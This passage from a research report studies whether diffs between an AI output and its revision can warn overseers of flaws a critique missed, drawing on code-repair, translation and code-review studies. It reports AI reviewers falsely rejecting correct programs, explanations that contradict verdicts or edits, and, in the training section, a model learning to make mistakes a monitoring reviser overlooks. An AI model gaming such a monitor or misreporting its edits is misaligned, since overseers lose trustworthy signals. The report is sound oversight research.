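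| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | whole file | correct | 0.040 | 0.165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | search and replace | incorrect | 0.023 | 0.261 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | whole file | incorrect | 0.101 | 0.073 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | search and replace | correct | 0.041 | 0.424 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | whole file | correct | 0.016 | 0.099 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | search and replace | incorrect | 0.004 | 0.440 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | whole file | incorrect | 0.019 | 0.063 |

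A program that starts out correct can break and later recover, so every row has both a damage rate and a repair rate. When Gemini started from correct code and made search-and-replace edits, it broke a correct program 29.3% of the time and repaired a wrong one 6.2% of the time. Damage was more common than repair in every row except Gemini's whole-file rewrites of programs that started out wrong. When the models chose tokens with some randomness, all the rates fell, and damage was more common than repair in every row.

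These rates count changes in correctness, not edits. Because a program can't break unless it is changed, the damage rate is a minimum for how often a model changed a correct program. The repair rate is likewise a minimum for incorrect programs, though probably a much looser one, because most edits to a wrong program leave it wrong. The table therefore shows that the models changed correct programs often enough to make a diff weak evidence of a bug, but not that they changed correct programs more often than incorrect ones.

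Some of the endless cycles, in which the model kept making and undoing the same changes, alternated between a correct program and an incorrect one. In a two-step cycle, both diffs are the same size, so an overseer who saw only one round could not tell from the size whether the model had repaired the program or broken it.

The experiment probably makes revision look worse than it would in ordinary oversight. The models were small, and their prompt contained the program without the contest problem, so they had to guess what the program should do. Tao and colleagues' models, which could read the question, changed wrong multiple-choice answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. That is good evidence that flawed outputs can change more often than correct ones, at least when the output is a short answer. But a switch between options is easy to detect, whereas a model that rewrites an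 essay or a program nearly always changes something, so the overseer would have to decide how much change, or what kind, counts as a warning.

### How many alarms would be right

Even an alarm that goes off much more often for flawed outputs than for sound ones will usually be wrong if flawed outputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are flawed. A diff alarm goes off for 80% of the flawed outputs and 30% of the sound ones. A critic objects to 60% of the flawed outputs and 5% of the sound ones.

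| | Flawed outputs caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | All alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff alarm | 80 | 270 | 350 | 23% |
| Critic | 60 | 45 | 105 | 57% |

The diff alarm catches more flaws, but fewer than a quarter of its alarms are right. Bayes' theorem, written in terms of odds, gives the general rule:

odds of a flaw after an alarm = odds before × (alarm rate for flawed outputs / alarm rate for sound outputs)

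The odds that an output is flawed start at 1 to 9. An alarm from the diff multiplies them by 80/30, or about 2.7, and one from the critic multiplies them by 60/5, or 12. With the ratios that Tao and colleagues found, between 25% and 70% of alarms would be right. The 30% alarm rate for sound outputs is invented, but it isn't especially pessimistic, since Gemini broke correct programs almost that often and may have changed others harmlessly.

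The diff, however, is meant to warn the overseer where a critique is missing. The critic in the example raises no objection to 895 outputs, of which 40 (4.5%) are flawed. If the diff alarm works as well on these outputs as on the rest, it catches 32 of the 40 flawed outputs and raises about 257 false alarms, so 11% of its alarms are correct. An overseer would read about nine outputs for each flawed one found, compared with 22 when picking at random. That might be worthwhile for software in a medical device but hardly for routine summaries.

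The true figure is probably lower than 11%, because flaws that a critic misses are likely to be harder for a reviser too. In the worst case, the 20 flaws that the diff alarm misses are all among the 40 that the critic misses, and only about 7% of the alarms are correct.

### Where the changes fall

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) tests whether models confine their changes to the flaw. It plants between one and four single-line bugs in working programs, and nine models had to repair them with as few edits as possible. Two scores describe the resulting diffs:

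precision = (lines needed for the repairs that worked) / (all lines changed)

recall = (bugs repaired) / (bugs planted)

The precision score is slightly lenient, since a repair may use up to two more lines than the shortest one. These are the results for four of the models, in percent:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Programs that pass all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8 | 81.4 | 75.7 |
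| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4 | 83.5 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 45.0 | 71.2 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 39.7 | 71.7 | 76.1 |

GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but on average about 60% of the lines it changed contributed nothing to a repair. Newer models did somewhat better on a second set with longer bugs. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77.8% precision on that set, and GPT-5.5 reached 60.9%. The first set leaves out programs that at least seven of the nine models repaired perfectly, so precision on everyday bugs would be higher.

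The recall scores are more encouraging for an overseer. When a program had a bug, the repair was usually somewhere in the diff, even if other changes surrounded it. But every program in the benchmark had a bug, and most outputs in practice may be sound. Suppose a model changes ten lines in each of 100 flawed programs, and six of those lines are needed to fix the bug. If it also changes two lines in each of 900 sound programs, only 600 of its 2,800 changed lines (21%) repair anything.

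Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, call such unnecessary changes over-editing. They planted bugs in 400 short Python functions, about half of which needed only one token changed. One function had an off-by-one boundary that could be fixed by changing a single line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including code to validate the inputs, convert data types and handle missing values. Its version and the one-line repair pass the same five tests.

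Zhu and colleagues measured over-editing by comparing the size of the model's diff with the size of the known repair:

excess edit distance = d(revision, buggy program) − d(known repair, buggy program)

Here d is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one program into the other, divided by the length of the longer program. An excess of zero means the model changed no more than the known repair does. The average excess was 0.195 across 50 combinations of models and settings.

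The size of a diff was also a poor guide to how hard the flaw was to repair. Wrong limits in a list slice, such as x[a:b], led to the largest excess, 0.353, although the models repaired 87.4% of these bugs. Zhu and colleagues suggest the cause is ambiguity, since a one-token error can look like a missing safety check or unstable logic. This fits the evidence from the "buggy code" direction that a model's edits follow its belief about the code, which may be wrong.

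Changes that look unnecessary occasionally fix real bugs. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* examined a sample of revisions that passed the tests but had imperfect precision. In about two thirds, the model had modified correct code, and in 1.9% it had fixed a real bug that was missing from the benchmark's list. Finding such overlooked bugs is the main reason to use diffs as a warning signal, but an overseer would have to read about 50 of these diffs to find one.

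### Telling repairs from other edits

Many needless edits look like repairs. Zhu and colleagues classified 530 working revisions with very large excess distances and found that 64.2% added broad validation, checks or fallbacks. In a diff, a needless check for missing input looks the same as one that fixes a flaw. To tell them apart, the overseer has to know whether the function can receive missing input, and an overseer who knew that might have found the flaw without the diff. The extra edits are also not always harmless, because 34.7% of these revisions changed the function's return value or side effects.

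The diff also depends on how the author happened to write the code. Pirouzkhah, Serbout and Bacchelli (2026), in *Consistent or Sensitive?*, tested five tools that revise Java methods in response to a reviewer's comment. They took methods for which a tool had reproduced the developers' own revision exactly, and rewrote each one without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables or by reversing an if-else condition and swapping the two branches. They tried nine kinds of rewrite, and in the worst case a tool no longer reproduced the developers' revision for 45.3% of the methods. Rewriting the lines that the comment referred to reduced accuracy the most.

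A revision that no longer matches the developers' exactly may still contain the repair, so Pirouzkhah and colleagues also checked whether it included all of the developers' edits, whatever else it changed. When the code was reworded to store a method's result in a variable before returning it, the T5 model lost 33.3% of its exact matches, but the developers' edits were missing in only 4.0% of cases. When the branches of an if-else statement were swapped, GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 40.9% of its exact matches, and the developers' edits were missing in 25.8% of cases, although some of these revisions may have contained a different valid repair.

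In the T5 case, the repair mostly survived while the edits around it changed. In the GPT-3.5 case, the repair often seems to have been lost. These are old models, and newer ones may be more consistent, but the tools had a human comment specifying what to repair, which a model revising directly would not have. Directing the tools more explicitly to the right lines rarely helped. When Pirouzkhah and colleagues inserted the comment into the code, GPT-3.5 Turbo's exact matches fell by a further 28.8 percentage points on average.

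### Edits as a measure of quality in translation

Researchers in machine translation have used edits as a sign of flaws for two decades. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, defined translation edit rate (TER) as

TER = (number of edits needed to match a reference translation) / (average number of words in the references)

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces a word, or moves a run of words. In one example, the reference translation has "Saudi Arabia" denying information published in "the American New York Times". The machine translation has "the Saudis" instead, puts "this week" in a different place and leaves out "American". Matching the reference takes two replacements, one move and one insertion. That is four edits for a reference of 13 words, or 31%, although the two sentences mean almost the same thing.

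Snover and colleagues introduced a human-targeted version, HTER, to avoid penalizing harmless differences. A person edits the machine's translation until it is fluent and has the right meaning, and the score measures the edits between the machine's version and the corrected one. This lowered the average edit rate from 49.6% to 33.5%. HTER in effect measures the diff between an output and a person's revision of it.

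Snover and colleagues had to coach even human revisers to minimize the edit rate, because the revisers might otherwise have taken the easiest route and copied a reference. The researchers also left the length of the corrected version out of the denominator, in case "crafty annotators" lowered the score by writing longer versions.

Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2016), in *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?*, criticized the evidence for HTER. The original study had used one language pair and two translation systems, one known to be good and the other poor, and had coached its editors to minimize the score being tested. Graham and colleagues repeated the comparison with 131 systems, nine language pairs and editors whose only coaching was an instruction to make as few changes as possible. HTER's correlation with human quality ratings ranged from 0.54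 to 0.78 across language pairs, compared with 0.04 to 0.51 for ordinary TER.

A careful human diff therefore provides a fair amount of information about a translation's quality, but Graham and colleagues still recommended asking people to rate translations directly. *Edit Distances and Their Applications to Downstream Tasks* (do Carmo and Kanojia, 2024) adds that edit distances imperfectly record what an editor corrected, because the fewest edits that turn one sentence into another may not be the ones the editor made.

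Automatic revisers have more trouble than people keeping their edits small. In 2025, teams at WMT, the main annual machine-translation conference, competed to correct translations with as few changes as possible, using quality scores and marked error passages they were given. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that minimal editing was difficult even with this help. Alongside the main score, the competition's task description (WMT, 2025) uses a gain-to-edit ratio, which measures how much a system improves a translation relative to how much it changes.

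The winning entry, described in *Can QE-informed (Re)Translation lead to Error Correction?* (Padmanabhan, 2025), collected fresh translations from several models and chose the best. This raised the average score on COMET, an automatic quality measure, by 0.0201. A second method, which had a model replace only the marked errors, lowered the score by 0.0108. Retranslating therefore worked better than correcting the marked errors, but the diff between two independent translations gives little indication of where the errors in the old one were. WMT (2026) later introduced a separate task for recognizing passages without errors. A diff alarm needs that ability because most of its false alarms come from sound outputs.

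### Training against the signal

Developers can easily train a model to make smaller edits. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, with planted bugs as the training material. A revision that failed the tests earned −0.2, and one that passed earned

reward = 0.1 − excess edit distance

Zhu and colleagues tested the trained models on kinds of bugs absent from training. A model rewarded only for correctness repaired 73.5% of the programs, with an excess distance of 0.189. A model also penalized for excess edits repaired 78.2%, with an excess distance of 0.050. Training a small set of added parameters worked almost as well as training the whole model, so they regard minimal editing as a stylistic preference rather than a new coding skill.

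The training method made a large difference. When Zhu and colleagues trained the model to imitate minimal repairs directly, it repaired 93.2% of the programs with familiar kinds of bugs but only 45.8% of those with unfamiliar ones. The successful repairs were very small in both cases, so an overseer who looked only at the size of these diffs could not have told that the model had become much worse at repairing unfamiliar bugs.

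Training for small edits might even improve the signal, since a model that makes fewer needless changes should cause fewer false alarms. But Zhu and colleagues' reward requires the known repair, which an overseer doesn't have in practice. Without it, the reward could penalize only the total size of the diff. Under the same formula, a correct repair with a total edit distance above 0.3 would earn less than −0.2, the reward for leaving the bug in place. The model would learn to repair small flaws and leave large ones alone, so the diff would give the least warning about the flaws that need the most extensive repairs.

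The model that writes the original output could adapt too. If developers reward it for work that the reviser leaves unchanged, it may learn to write better work or to make mistakes that the reviser tends to overlook. Correct but unusual work would be at a disadvantage because revisers often rewrite toward the usual version, and they would be less likely to change a mistake that looks conventional. None of these studies trained a model against an overseer that monitors diffs, so nobody knows how quickly the signal would deteriorate. Developers could avoid much of the pressure on the model to adapt by using diffs only to select outputs for human inspection and keeping them out of the reward.

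### Making the diff more informative

The easiest remedy is to ask for the smallest edit that repairs the output. When Zhu and colleagues added a request to "keep as much of the original code as possible", the average excess distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of programs repaired rose by 2.3 percentage points. The models with the largest excess distances improved most, with GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort falling from 0.299 to 0.159.

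Models still make many needless edits when told to edit minimally. The precision scores in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* come from models given that instruction, and without it GPT-5.1-Codex's precision fell below 20%. Extra attempts and error messages from tests helped models repair more bugs but did not make their edits more precise. With both, the coding agent Claude Code reached only about 50% precision.

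Forcing a model to work in small patches differs from asking it to preserve what it can. Wang-Lin and colleagues' models broke correct programs more often when they made search-and-replace edits than when they rewrote the whole file. An overseer may therefore do better to request a complete new version and tell the model to leave sound parts alone. That instruction could also prevent some unflagged repairs that happen only because the model rewrites everything in its usual form. The rise in successful repairs suggests that this loss is small, but the prompt in those tests told the model there was something to fix.

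Another remedy is to request several revisions and keep only the changes that recur. Suppose each revision has a 60% chance of including a real repair and a 20% chance of including a particular needless edit. If the overseer keeps changes that appear in at least three of five independent revisions, the repair survives 68% of the time and the needless edit 6% of the time. A sound program with five places where a needless edit is this likely would then cause a false alarm 26% of the time, compared with 67% for a single revision.

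The weak point of this calculation is the assumption of independence. A model that habitually adds input checks will add them in most of its revisions, and a model that mistakes "Hello, Word!" for a typo may correct it every time. These changes would pass the filter along with the real repairs. Using revisions from several models should help, as long as the models have different habits. The overseer could also reword the program before each revision, as Pirouzkhah and colleagues did, and keep the changes that don't depend on the wording. None of the experiments described here has tested either approach.

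*MQM-APE* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) applies a related filter to critiques of translations. A model first lists the errors in a translation. For each error, it then produces a version that corrects only that error, and it keeps the error on the list only if it judges the new version better than the original.

The filter made the error lists somewhat more accurate for all eight models that Lu and colleagues tested. For Llama 3 70B, the share of the marked text that human annotators had also marked rose from 16.2% to 17.2%, and the best model reached only 21.4%. Discarding errors at random made the resulting quality scores less accurate, which suggests that the filter selected for real errors. But it works only on errors that the model has already reported, so it can remove false complaints but can't find flaws the model missed.

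An overseer could adapt the method to diffs by splitting a revision into individual changes, applying each one separately to the original, and checking whether it is an improvement. This might uncover flaws the critique missed. The results would depend heavily on the judge, however, because a model that rewrites toward the usual version is likely to prefer that version when comparing the two. Some repairs also require several changes at once, so the individual changes would fail this test.

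Finally, the overseer can ask the model to explain each change afterwards. A good explanation turns an edit into a critique, which a person can check and another model can dispute. But models can also explain edits that make no sense. In one of Wang-Lin and colleagues' two-step cycles, Gemini explained that a length should be l − k + 1, but its edit replaced that expression with l − k. In the next round it objected to l − k + 1 but restored it. Another time it described a misplaced statement as a bug, then replaced the lines with identical ones.

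Gemini wrote these explanations just before the edits, and explanations written afterwards may be no more reliable, since the model would be justifying a change it had already made. It is safer for the overseer to show the model both versions of a passage in a new conversation, without indicating which is the original, and ask which is correct and why. The overseer then repeats the question with the order reversed. If the answer depends on the order, the change is a poor reason for an alarm. If the model chooses the revision both times and identifies a specific fault in the original, the overseer has the critique that was missing. With a program, the overseer can also run both versions against tests, which doesn't depend on the model's explanation.

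## Comments, patches and executed fixes in AI code review

A programmer can run an original program and its revision on the same inputs and see where their outputs differ, so code review is a good place to test whether a revision can expose a flaw that a critique missed. Two recent studies ran the fixes that AI reviewers proposed, and others have measured what people do with AI tools' comments and patches.

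### Longer requests make reviewers stricter

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 short Python tasks from the public benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task had a written requirement, a correct program and a buggy version. The models had to judge whether a program met its requirement without running any code. The first of three prompts asked only for a yes-or-no verdict, and the second also asked for a short explanation. The third asked for a verdict and, if it was no, an explanation and corrected code.

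On average, as described earlier, the longest prompt made the models stricter with correct and buggy programs alike, but they differed widely. These are their results on HumanEval, in percent:

| Model | False rejection, verdict only | False rejection, with explanation | False rejection, with explanation and fix | False acceptance, verdict only | False acceptance, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
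| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 17.1 | 6.1 |

Most of GPT-4o's increase appeared when it was asked for an explanation. Gemini and Mistral became slightly more lenient when they had to explain their judgments, and stricter only when they also had to supply a fix. Perhaps a request for a fix implies that something needs fixing. If so, asking for a critique and a revision in one prompt will produce more complaints than asking for a critique alone, which is another reason to collect the two separately.

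Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct programs. Of these, 48.2% claimed an error in the program's logic, often without an input on which the program would fail. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement the model had made up, 13.2% on a nonexistent mistake at a boundary (such as "less than" where "at most" belongs), and 11.7% on a misreading of the requirement. Few were about style or speed. A vague claim about faulty logic is hard to refute by reading, but the fix that comes with it makes the claim testable.

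### Explanations that seem to miss the bug

Jin and Chen also examined the explanations for correct rejections. GPT-4o compared each explanation with labels for the planted bug's symptom, such as incorrect output, and its type, such as a wrong value or a missing step. Depending on the model and the benchmark, explanations matched the symptom in 91% to 100% of cases but the type in only 38% to 75%.

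This result may overstate how often models reject a buggy program without knowing what is wrong with it. In one of the printed examples, a function that counts the digits of a number contained a loop that ran while n was not 12, when it should have run until n reached 0. The model's explanation quoted the faulty condition and stated that the loop should continue until the number becomes 0. This still counted as a mismatch, because the explanation described the bug as missing logic and the benchmark classed it as a misused value. By this report's definition, the model flagged the flaw, and a programmer could have corrected the loop from the explanation alone.

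The symptom score has the opposite weakness. Nearly any complaint about a broken function implies incorrect output, so a critic could match the symptom while blaming the wrong line. Farrag's judges checked each explanation against the planted defect and found the 99.5% match reported earlier. Newer models explain some of that improvement, but the stricter test of bug types probably explains much of the original gap.

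A more interesting kind of mismatch occurred between explanations and verdicts. GPT-4o checked whether each explanation supported the verdict that came with it, and found these contradictions:

| Model | Contradictions | Accepted the program but described defects | Rejected the program but described it as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 158 | 72% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 147 | 88% | 12% |
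| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 73% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 7% | 93% |

An overseer that read only Gemini's verdicts would have missed about 129 complaints. The prompts asked for the verdict first, so a model may have noticed a problem only while writing the explanation, after answering yes. The counts combine correct and buggy programs, so some of the complaints were surely false. The prompt requested new code only after a no, so the results don't show how the models would have revised these programs.

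### Settling the dispute by running the fix

To reduce false rejections, Jin and Chen built what they call a fix-guided verification filter. It applies when a reviewer rejects a program and proposes a fix. The filter runs the original program and the fix on the benchmark's own tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement. It then decides whether to keep the rejection:

| Original | Fix | Interpretation | Final verdict |
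|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs on the extra inputs | The fix was unnecessary | Accept |
| Passes | Fails | The fix broke a working program | Accept |
| Fails | Passes | The fix repaired a real bug | Reject |
| Fails | Fails | The extra tests demand too much, or the fix didn't work | The model judges again up to twice, with the failed tests in view; if the dispute remains, reject |

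The filter cut the average false rejection rate across the five models from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. Average false acceptance on HumanEval rose only slightly, from about 3.7% to 4.6%, because a few buggy programs passed the tests and the filter overturned their correct rejections.

A reviewer can do much of this with the benchmark's tests alone. If the original program passes a thorough set of tests, the reviewer can accept it without looking at any fix. The fix becomes useful on inputs that have no recorded correct answer, because the filter can still check whether the original and fixed programs agree.

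The second row of the table is the weakest part of the design. A bad fix doesn't show that the complaint behind it was wrong, since models sometimes identify a bug and then fail to repair it. If the tests also miss the bug, the filter discards a valid warning because the reviewer couldn't write the fix. Treating a failed fix as no evidence either way would be safer, though the filter would then correct fewer false rejections.

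The table also leaves out a case that turned out to be important, where both programs pass the benchmark's tests but give different outputs on one of the extra inputs. One of them must then be wrong, unless the requirement allows both answers.

### A replication with corrected tests

Farrag repeated the study in November 2026 with six newer models and found that part of the original scoring didn't work. The released MBPP tests defined their checks but never called them. An invented test in the same form looks like this:

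```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate(5) == 25
```

These lines only describe a check, which doesn't run until another line, such as `check(square)`, applies it to a program. The released verification code lacked such calls for MBPP, so it passed every MBPP program that loaded, including 252 buggy ones. When Farrag added the missing calls, none of the buggy programs passed, and 26 of the 533 supposedly correct ones failed. The original filter therefore had to rely on GPT-4o's extra tests for MBPP, which makes its result there less trustworthy than its result on HumanEval.

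MBPP had other problems. Its 533 pairs came from only 91 tasks, so one mislabeled program could count against a reviewer several times. More than half of the distinct buggy versions didn't compile, mostly because of faulty indentation, which reviewers were told in the prompt to ignore. With the indentation restored, 28 of them were identical to an apparently correct program, so a reviewer that followed its instructions and accepted one would have lost a mark.

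Some requirements were also wrong. One task is to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input, but its example gives 4 for an input of 5, and 4! is 24, which is not divisible by 5. The "correct" program returns 6 for an input of 7, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7.

Farrag corrected the labels in two stages. The first, the audit, kept only programs whose labels agreed with the strongest public tests, and added Java translations of the HumanEval tasks. This left 424 correct and 612 buggy programs. The second, the adjudication, compared disputed programs with their written requirements and revealed that 79 of the 424 "correct" programs fail on some valid input. False rejection depended heavily on which labels were used:

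| Models and labels | Verdict only | With explanation and fix | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% | 18.8 |
| Farrag's models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% | 5.4 |
| Farrag's models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% | 5.4 |
| Farrag's models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% | 2.2 |

The first two rows show that the newer models were much less prone to false rejection even when the labels were equally bad. The last two rows show that many of their remaining "false" rejections were right. The longer prompt still made all six models stricter on the audited labels. False rejection rose by roughly half, as it had in the earlier study.

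The adjudicated rates may be slightly too low. Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected, so some defective programs that every model accepted probably still count as correct.

Stronger models again did better. On the audited labels, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs under the longest prompt, compared with 18.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. The longer prompt raised Opus's false rejection rate by 1.9 percentage points and Haiku's by 7.8.

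For a developer, the longer request looks worthwhile. If a team submits 100 programs and ten are buggy, asking for an explanation and a fix adds about two false alarms at the adjudicated rates. The team also gets an explanation for nearly every bug the reviewer catches and about nine fixes that pass the tests. About a third of the rejected programs would still be correct, because there are nine times as many correct programs as buggy ones.

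### When the fix is right and the "correct" program is wrong

Farrag also reran the original filter, this time with the MBPP checks switched on. The six models had rejected audited "correct" Python programs 195 times, each time with a fix that the filter could run. It overturned 62 of these rejections:

| Result of running both programs | Rejections | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Same output on every generated input | 39 | Overturned |
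| The fix failed where the original worked | 23 | Overturned |
| Different outputs on some generated input | 82 | Kept |
| The original crashed or didn't finish on an input that the fix could handle | 35 | Kept |
| Inconclusive | 16 | Kept |

This reduced false rejection from 12.5% to 8.6%, a much smaller improvement than in the original study. One reason is that many of the rejections the filter kept were correct. Farrag replayed the 82 cases in which the outputs differed, and in 64 of them the requirement allowed the input. The fix gave the required output in 57 of those 64, while the "correct" program did so in only two. Most of the crashes also happened on valid inputs.

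Typical inputs were very large integers, text with unusual characters, negative numbers or fractions, and lists with repeated values. The benchmarks' examples don't include such cases, so the programs had passed for years. For example, a hypothetical Python program might halve an even number n by computing `int(n / 2)`. This works for everyday numbers, but ordinary division stores its result with limited precision, so for 18,014,398,509,481,986 the program returns 9,007,199,254,740,992, which is one too low. A model that rewrites the line as `n // 2` fixes the error, but it might make that change either because it noticed the bug or because `n // 2` is the usual way to write it.

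Comparing behavior avoids some problems of comparing text. Renaming a variable or reordering two independent lines makes a diff longer but leaves the outputs unchanged, so the comparison doesn't flag it. When the outputs differ, the overseer gets a specific input and two competing answers. A person who can't follow the code may still be able to tell from the requirement which answer is right. In the halving example, the reader only has to double both results. The comparison therefore gives the overseer much of what a critique would, even if the model didn't write one.

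The 57 cases aren't independent, however, because the 82 differences came from only 28 programs. The reviewer had also already rejected each program, and its explanations often named the real defect, so none of the cases is a repair of unflagged code. The programs were short functions with fairly precise requirements. In a large application, it may be hard to tell which of two behaviors anyone wanted.

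Running a fix is also a good way to discover that it is harmful. Among rejected programs that the adjudication hadn't shown to be defective, 35 of 121 fixes (28.9%) failed the tests or didn't run. The margin of error is wide, from 14% to 44%, and the requirement was ambiguous for about half of these programs. In the full audited set, 71 of 406 fixes failed or didn't run, 21 of them for reasons that are easy to catch: the model had renamed a method, changed the type of a result or used a package that wasn't installed. The other 50 ran and gave wrong answers.

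The two findings are compatible because they concern different programs. When a revision behaves differently from the original, the difference tends to expose a fault in the original if the original was faulty, and a fault in the revision if the original was sound. An overseer who sees only that the outputs differ has to check the requirement to find out which case applies.

Whether the overseer runs both the original program and the fix also matters. In a side experiment, Farrag let OpenAI's coding agent Codex review 300 HumanEval programs with permission to run code. The agent ran commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of these it first replaced the program with its own fix and then ran only the fix. That can show that the fix works, but not that the original was broken. Codex rejected 18.2% of the correct programs, while the six models without tools averaged 8.8% on the same benchmark. Testing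 only the fix may not explain this difference, since the models also differ, but it could not have corrected a mistaken rejection.

Running the original program only on the requirement's own examples barely reduced false rejection. When Farrag showed reviewers the results, the rate fell by 1.5 points on the audited labels and by a statistically negligible 0.4 points on the adjudicated ones. A program usually already handles the examples in its requirement, whereas the fixes led to inputs that it didn't handle.

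### The missing experiment

Neither study can show whether models repair bugs in programs they accept, because both requested a fix only after the model rejected a program. Most unflagged bugs would be in accepted programs. The rest would be in programs rejected with a mistaken explanation, and Farrag's judges found only four rejections that blamed a different defect.

The missing experiment would ask for a revision whatever verdict the critique reaches. It would otherwise follow the four-cell design, with a separate critique and revision of each program and a fresh program for comparison. The experimenter would run all versions on the same inputs, including at least one that exposes the bug. If the critique doesn't mention the bug but the revision gives the right output on that input, the revision is an unflagged repair.

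Current models accept hardly any of the planted bugs, so the 79 "correct" programs that turned out to be defective would be better material. Six models should have produced about 474 reviews of these programs. The models rejected audited "correct" programs with a usable fix 406 times. Of those rejections, 121 concerned programs without a proven defect, so about 285 concerned the defective ones. That leaves roughly 190 reviews in which a model accepted a program with a real bug, several times as many as the planted bugs provided. Each of the 79 programs already has a known input on which it fails.

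These programs would still be an imperfect sample. Nearly all of them were found because at least one model had rejected them, so bugs that every model overlooks are missing. Some of the fixes may also be in the models' training data, because the tasks have been public for years.

The experiment would also need correct programs, to show how often a revision changes the behavior of one that was accepted. The 28.9% figure is a poor guide to this because it comes from programs to which a model had already objected. Models may be more careful with code they consider correct, but a model that has to revise a program it sees nothing wrong with may invent something to change.

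### How many issues a reviewer may raise

Some repairs appear unflagged only because the critic could raise just one issue. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (Sun, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared two prompts on 1,438 real code changes in the programming language Go. One asked DeepSeek-V3 for the most important issue, and the other asked for all issues in order of importance.

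Sun and colleagues scored each comment by having a second, older model, CodeReviewer, revise the code based on it. A set of comments counted as successful if at least one of them led to exactly the revision that the developers had made. Single comments succeeded in 17.15% of cases, and lists averaging 3.1 comments succeeded in 21.83%. Comments by the original human reviewers succeeded in only 36.09%, because CodeReviewer often failed to carry out a good suggestion or carried it out with code that differed from the developers' version.

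In one case, a developer added a constant named `_defaultListEntriesPageSize`, and the human reviewer objected to the underscore because it goes against Go's naming conventions. When DeepSeek-V3 was limited to one comment, it produced a request to explain what the constant was for. When it could list several, that request came first and an objection to the underscore came second. If an experimenter had allowed only one comment and the model's revision had removed the underscore, the change would have looked like an unflagged repair.

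The model found some other issues only when it saw more of the project. In one case, a new function for deleting test data used an outdated version of an interface, `EventsV1alpha1`. Given only the changed lines, the model suggested checking that the data existed before deleting it, and it missed the outdated version even when it could list several issues. It found the problem after Sun and colleagues added similar code from another file in the same change, which used `EventsV1beta1`. However, adding a third type of related code to the best combination of two slightly lowered the success rate, and in some cases the model no longer raised an issue that it had found with less code.

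Combining comments from runs with and without extra context raised the success rate to 28.00% but produced 7.2 comments per change. To shorten the list, Sun and colleagues had CodeReviewer revise the code once for each comment. They dropped comments that left the code unchanged, and when two comments led to the same revision, they kept only the higher-ranked one. With a limit of five comments per change, this left 3.1 on average and kept nearly all of the successes.

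That last result is less impressive than it looks, because CodeReviewer both pruned the comments and scored them. A comment that leaves the code unchanged can never match the developers' revision, so removing it can't lower the score. The experiment does show that more than half of the comments were redundant or led to no change. But some comments are useful even if they don't lead to an immediate edit, such as a question about whether a function should exist. Like other filters that start from comments, this one also can't find a flaw that no comment mentions.

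### What people do with patches

If an overseer uses revisions as warnings, someone has to read them. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025) measured this burden at Meta in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*. After a human reviewer comments on a code change, their tool writes a patch that addresses the comment. In this report's terms, this is critique-conditioned revision with a human critic.

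In a randomized trial in late 2024, the patches were visible to both the code's author and the reviewer. Reviewers spent 6.7% more time looking at each change, and changes spent 5.5% longer in review. Reviewers said they felt responsible for checking the patches, even though the patches only implemented their own comments. Maddila and colleagues then collapsed the patches so reviewers had to click to see them. In a second trial, the slowdown was no longer statistically detectable, and authors applied the patches about as often as before.

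This is a warning for any scheme that shows reviewers diffs. The reviewers at Meta already knew what each patch was for, but a direct revision comes without a comment, so reviewers would presumably need longer to work out the reason for each change.

The same comment can also lead to different patches. In one example, a reviewer asked the author to check whether a key existed in a dictionary and to set a value if it didn't. GPT-4o wrote a working patch with an outdated function. A Llama model that Meta had trained on the company's own code used the modern function, and a version trained on 64,000 pairs of comments and patches did both steps with a single operator. All three patches addressed the comment, so their differences came from the models' coding tendencies rather than the flaw.

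With that last model, authors applied patches for 19.75% of the comments that called for a code change. The tool showed a patch only if it passed automatic checks or the reviewer approved it, and authors applied 28.74% of the patches they saw. The other patches weren't necessarily wrong. An author may prefer to write their own fix, and the tool couldn't always recognize a patch that the author had copied and altered.

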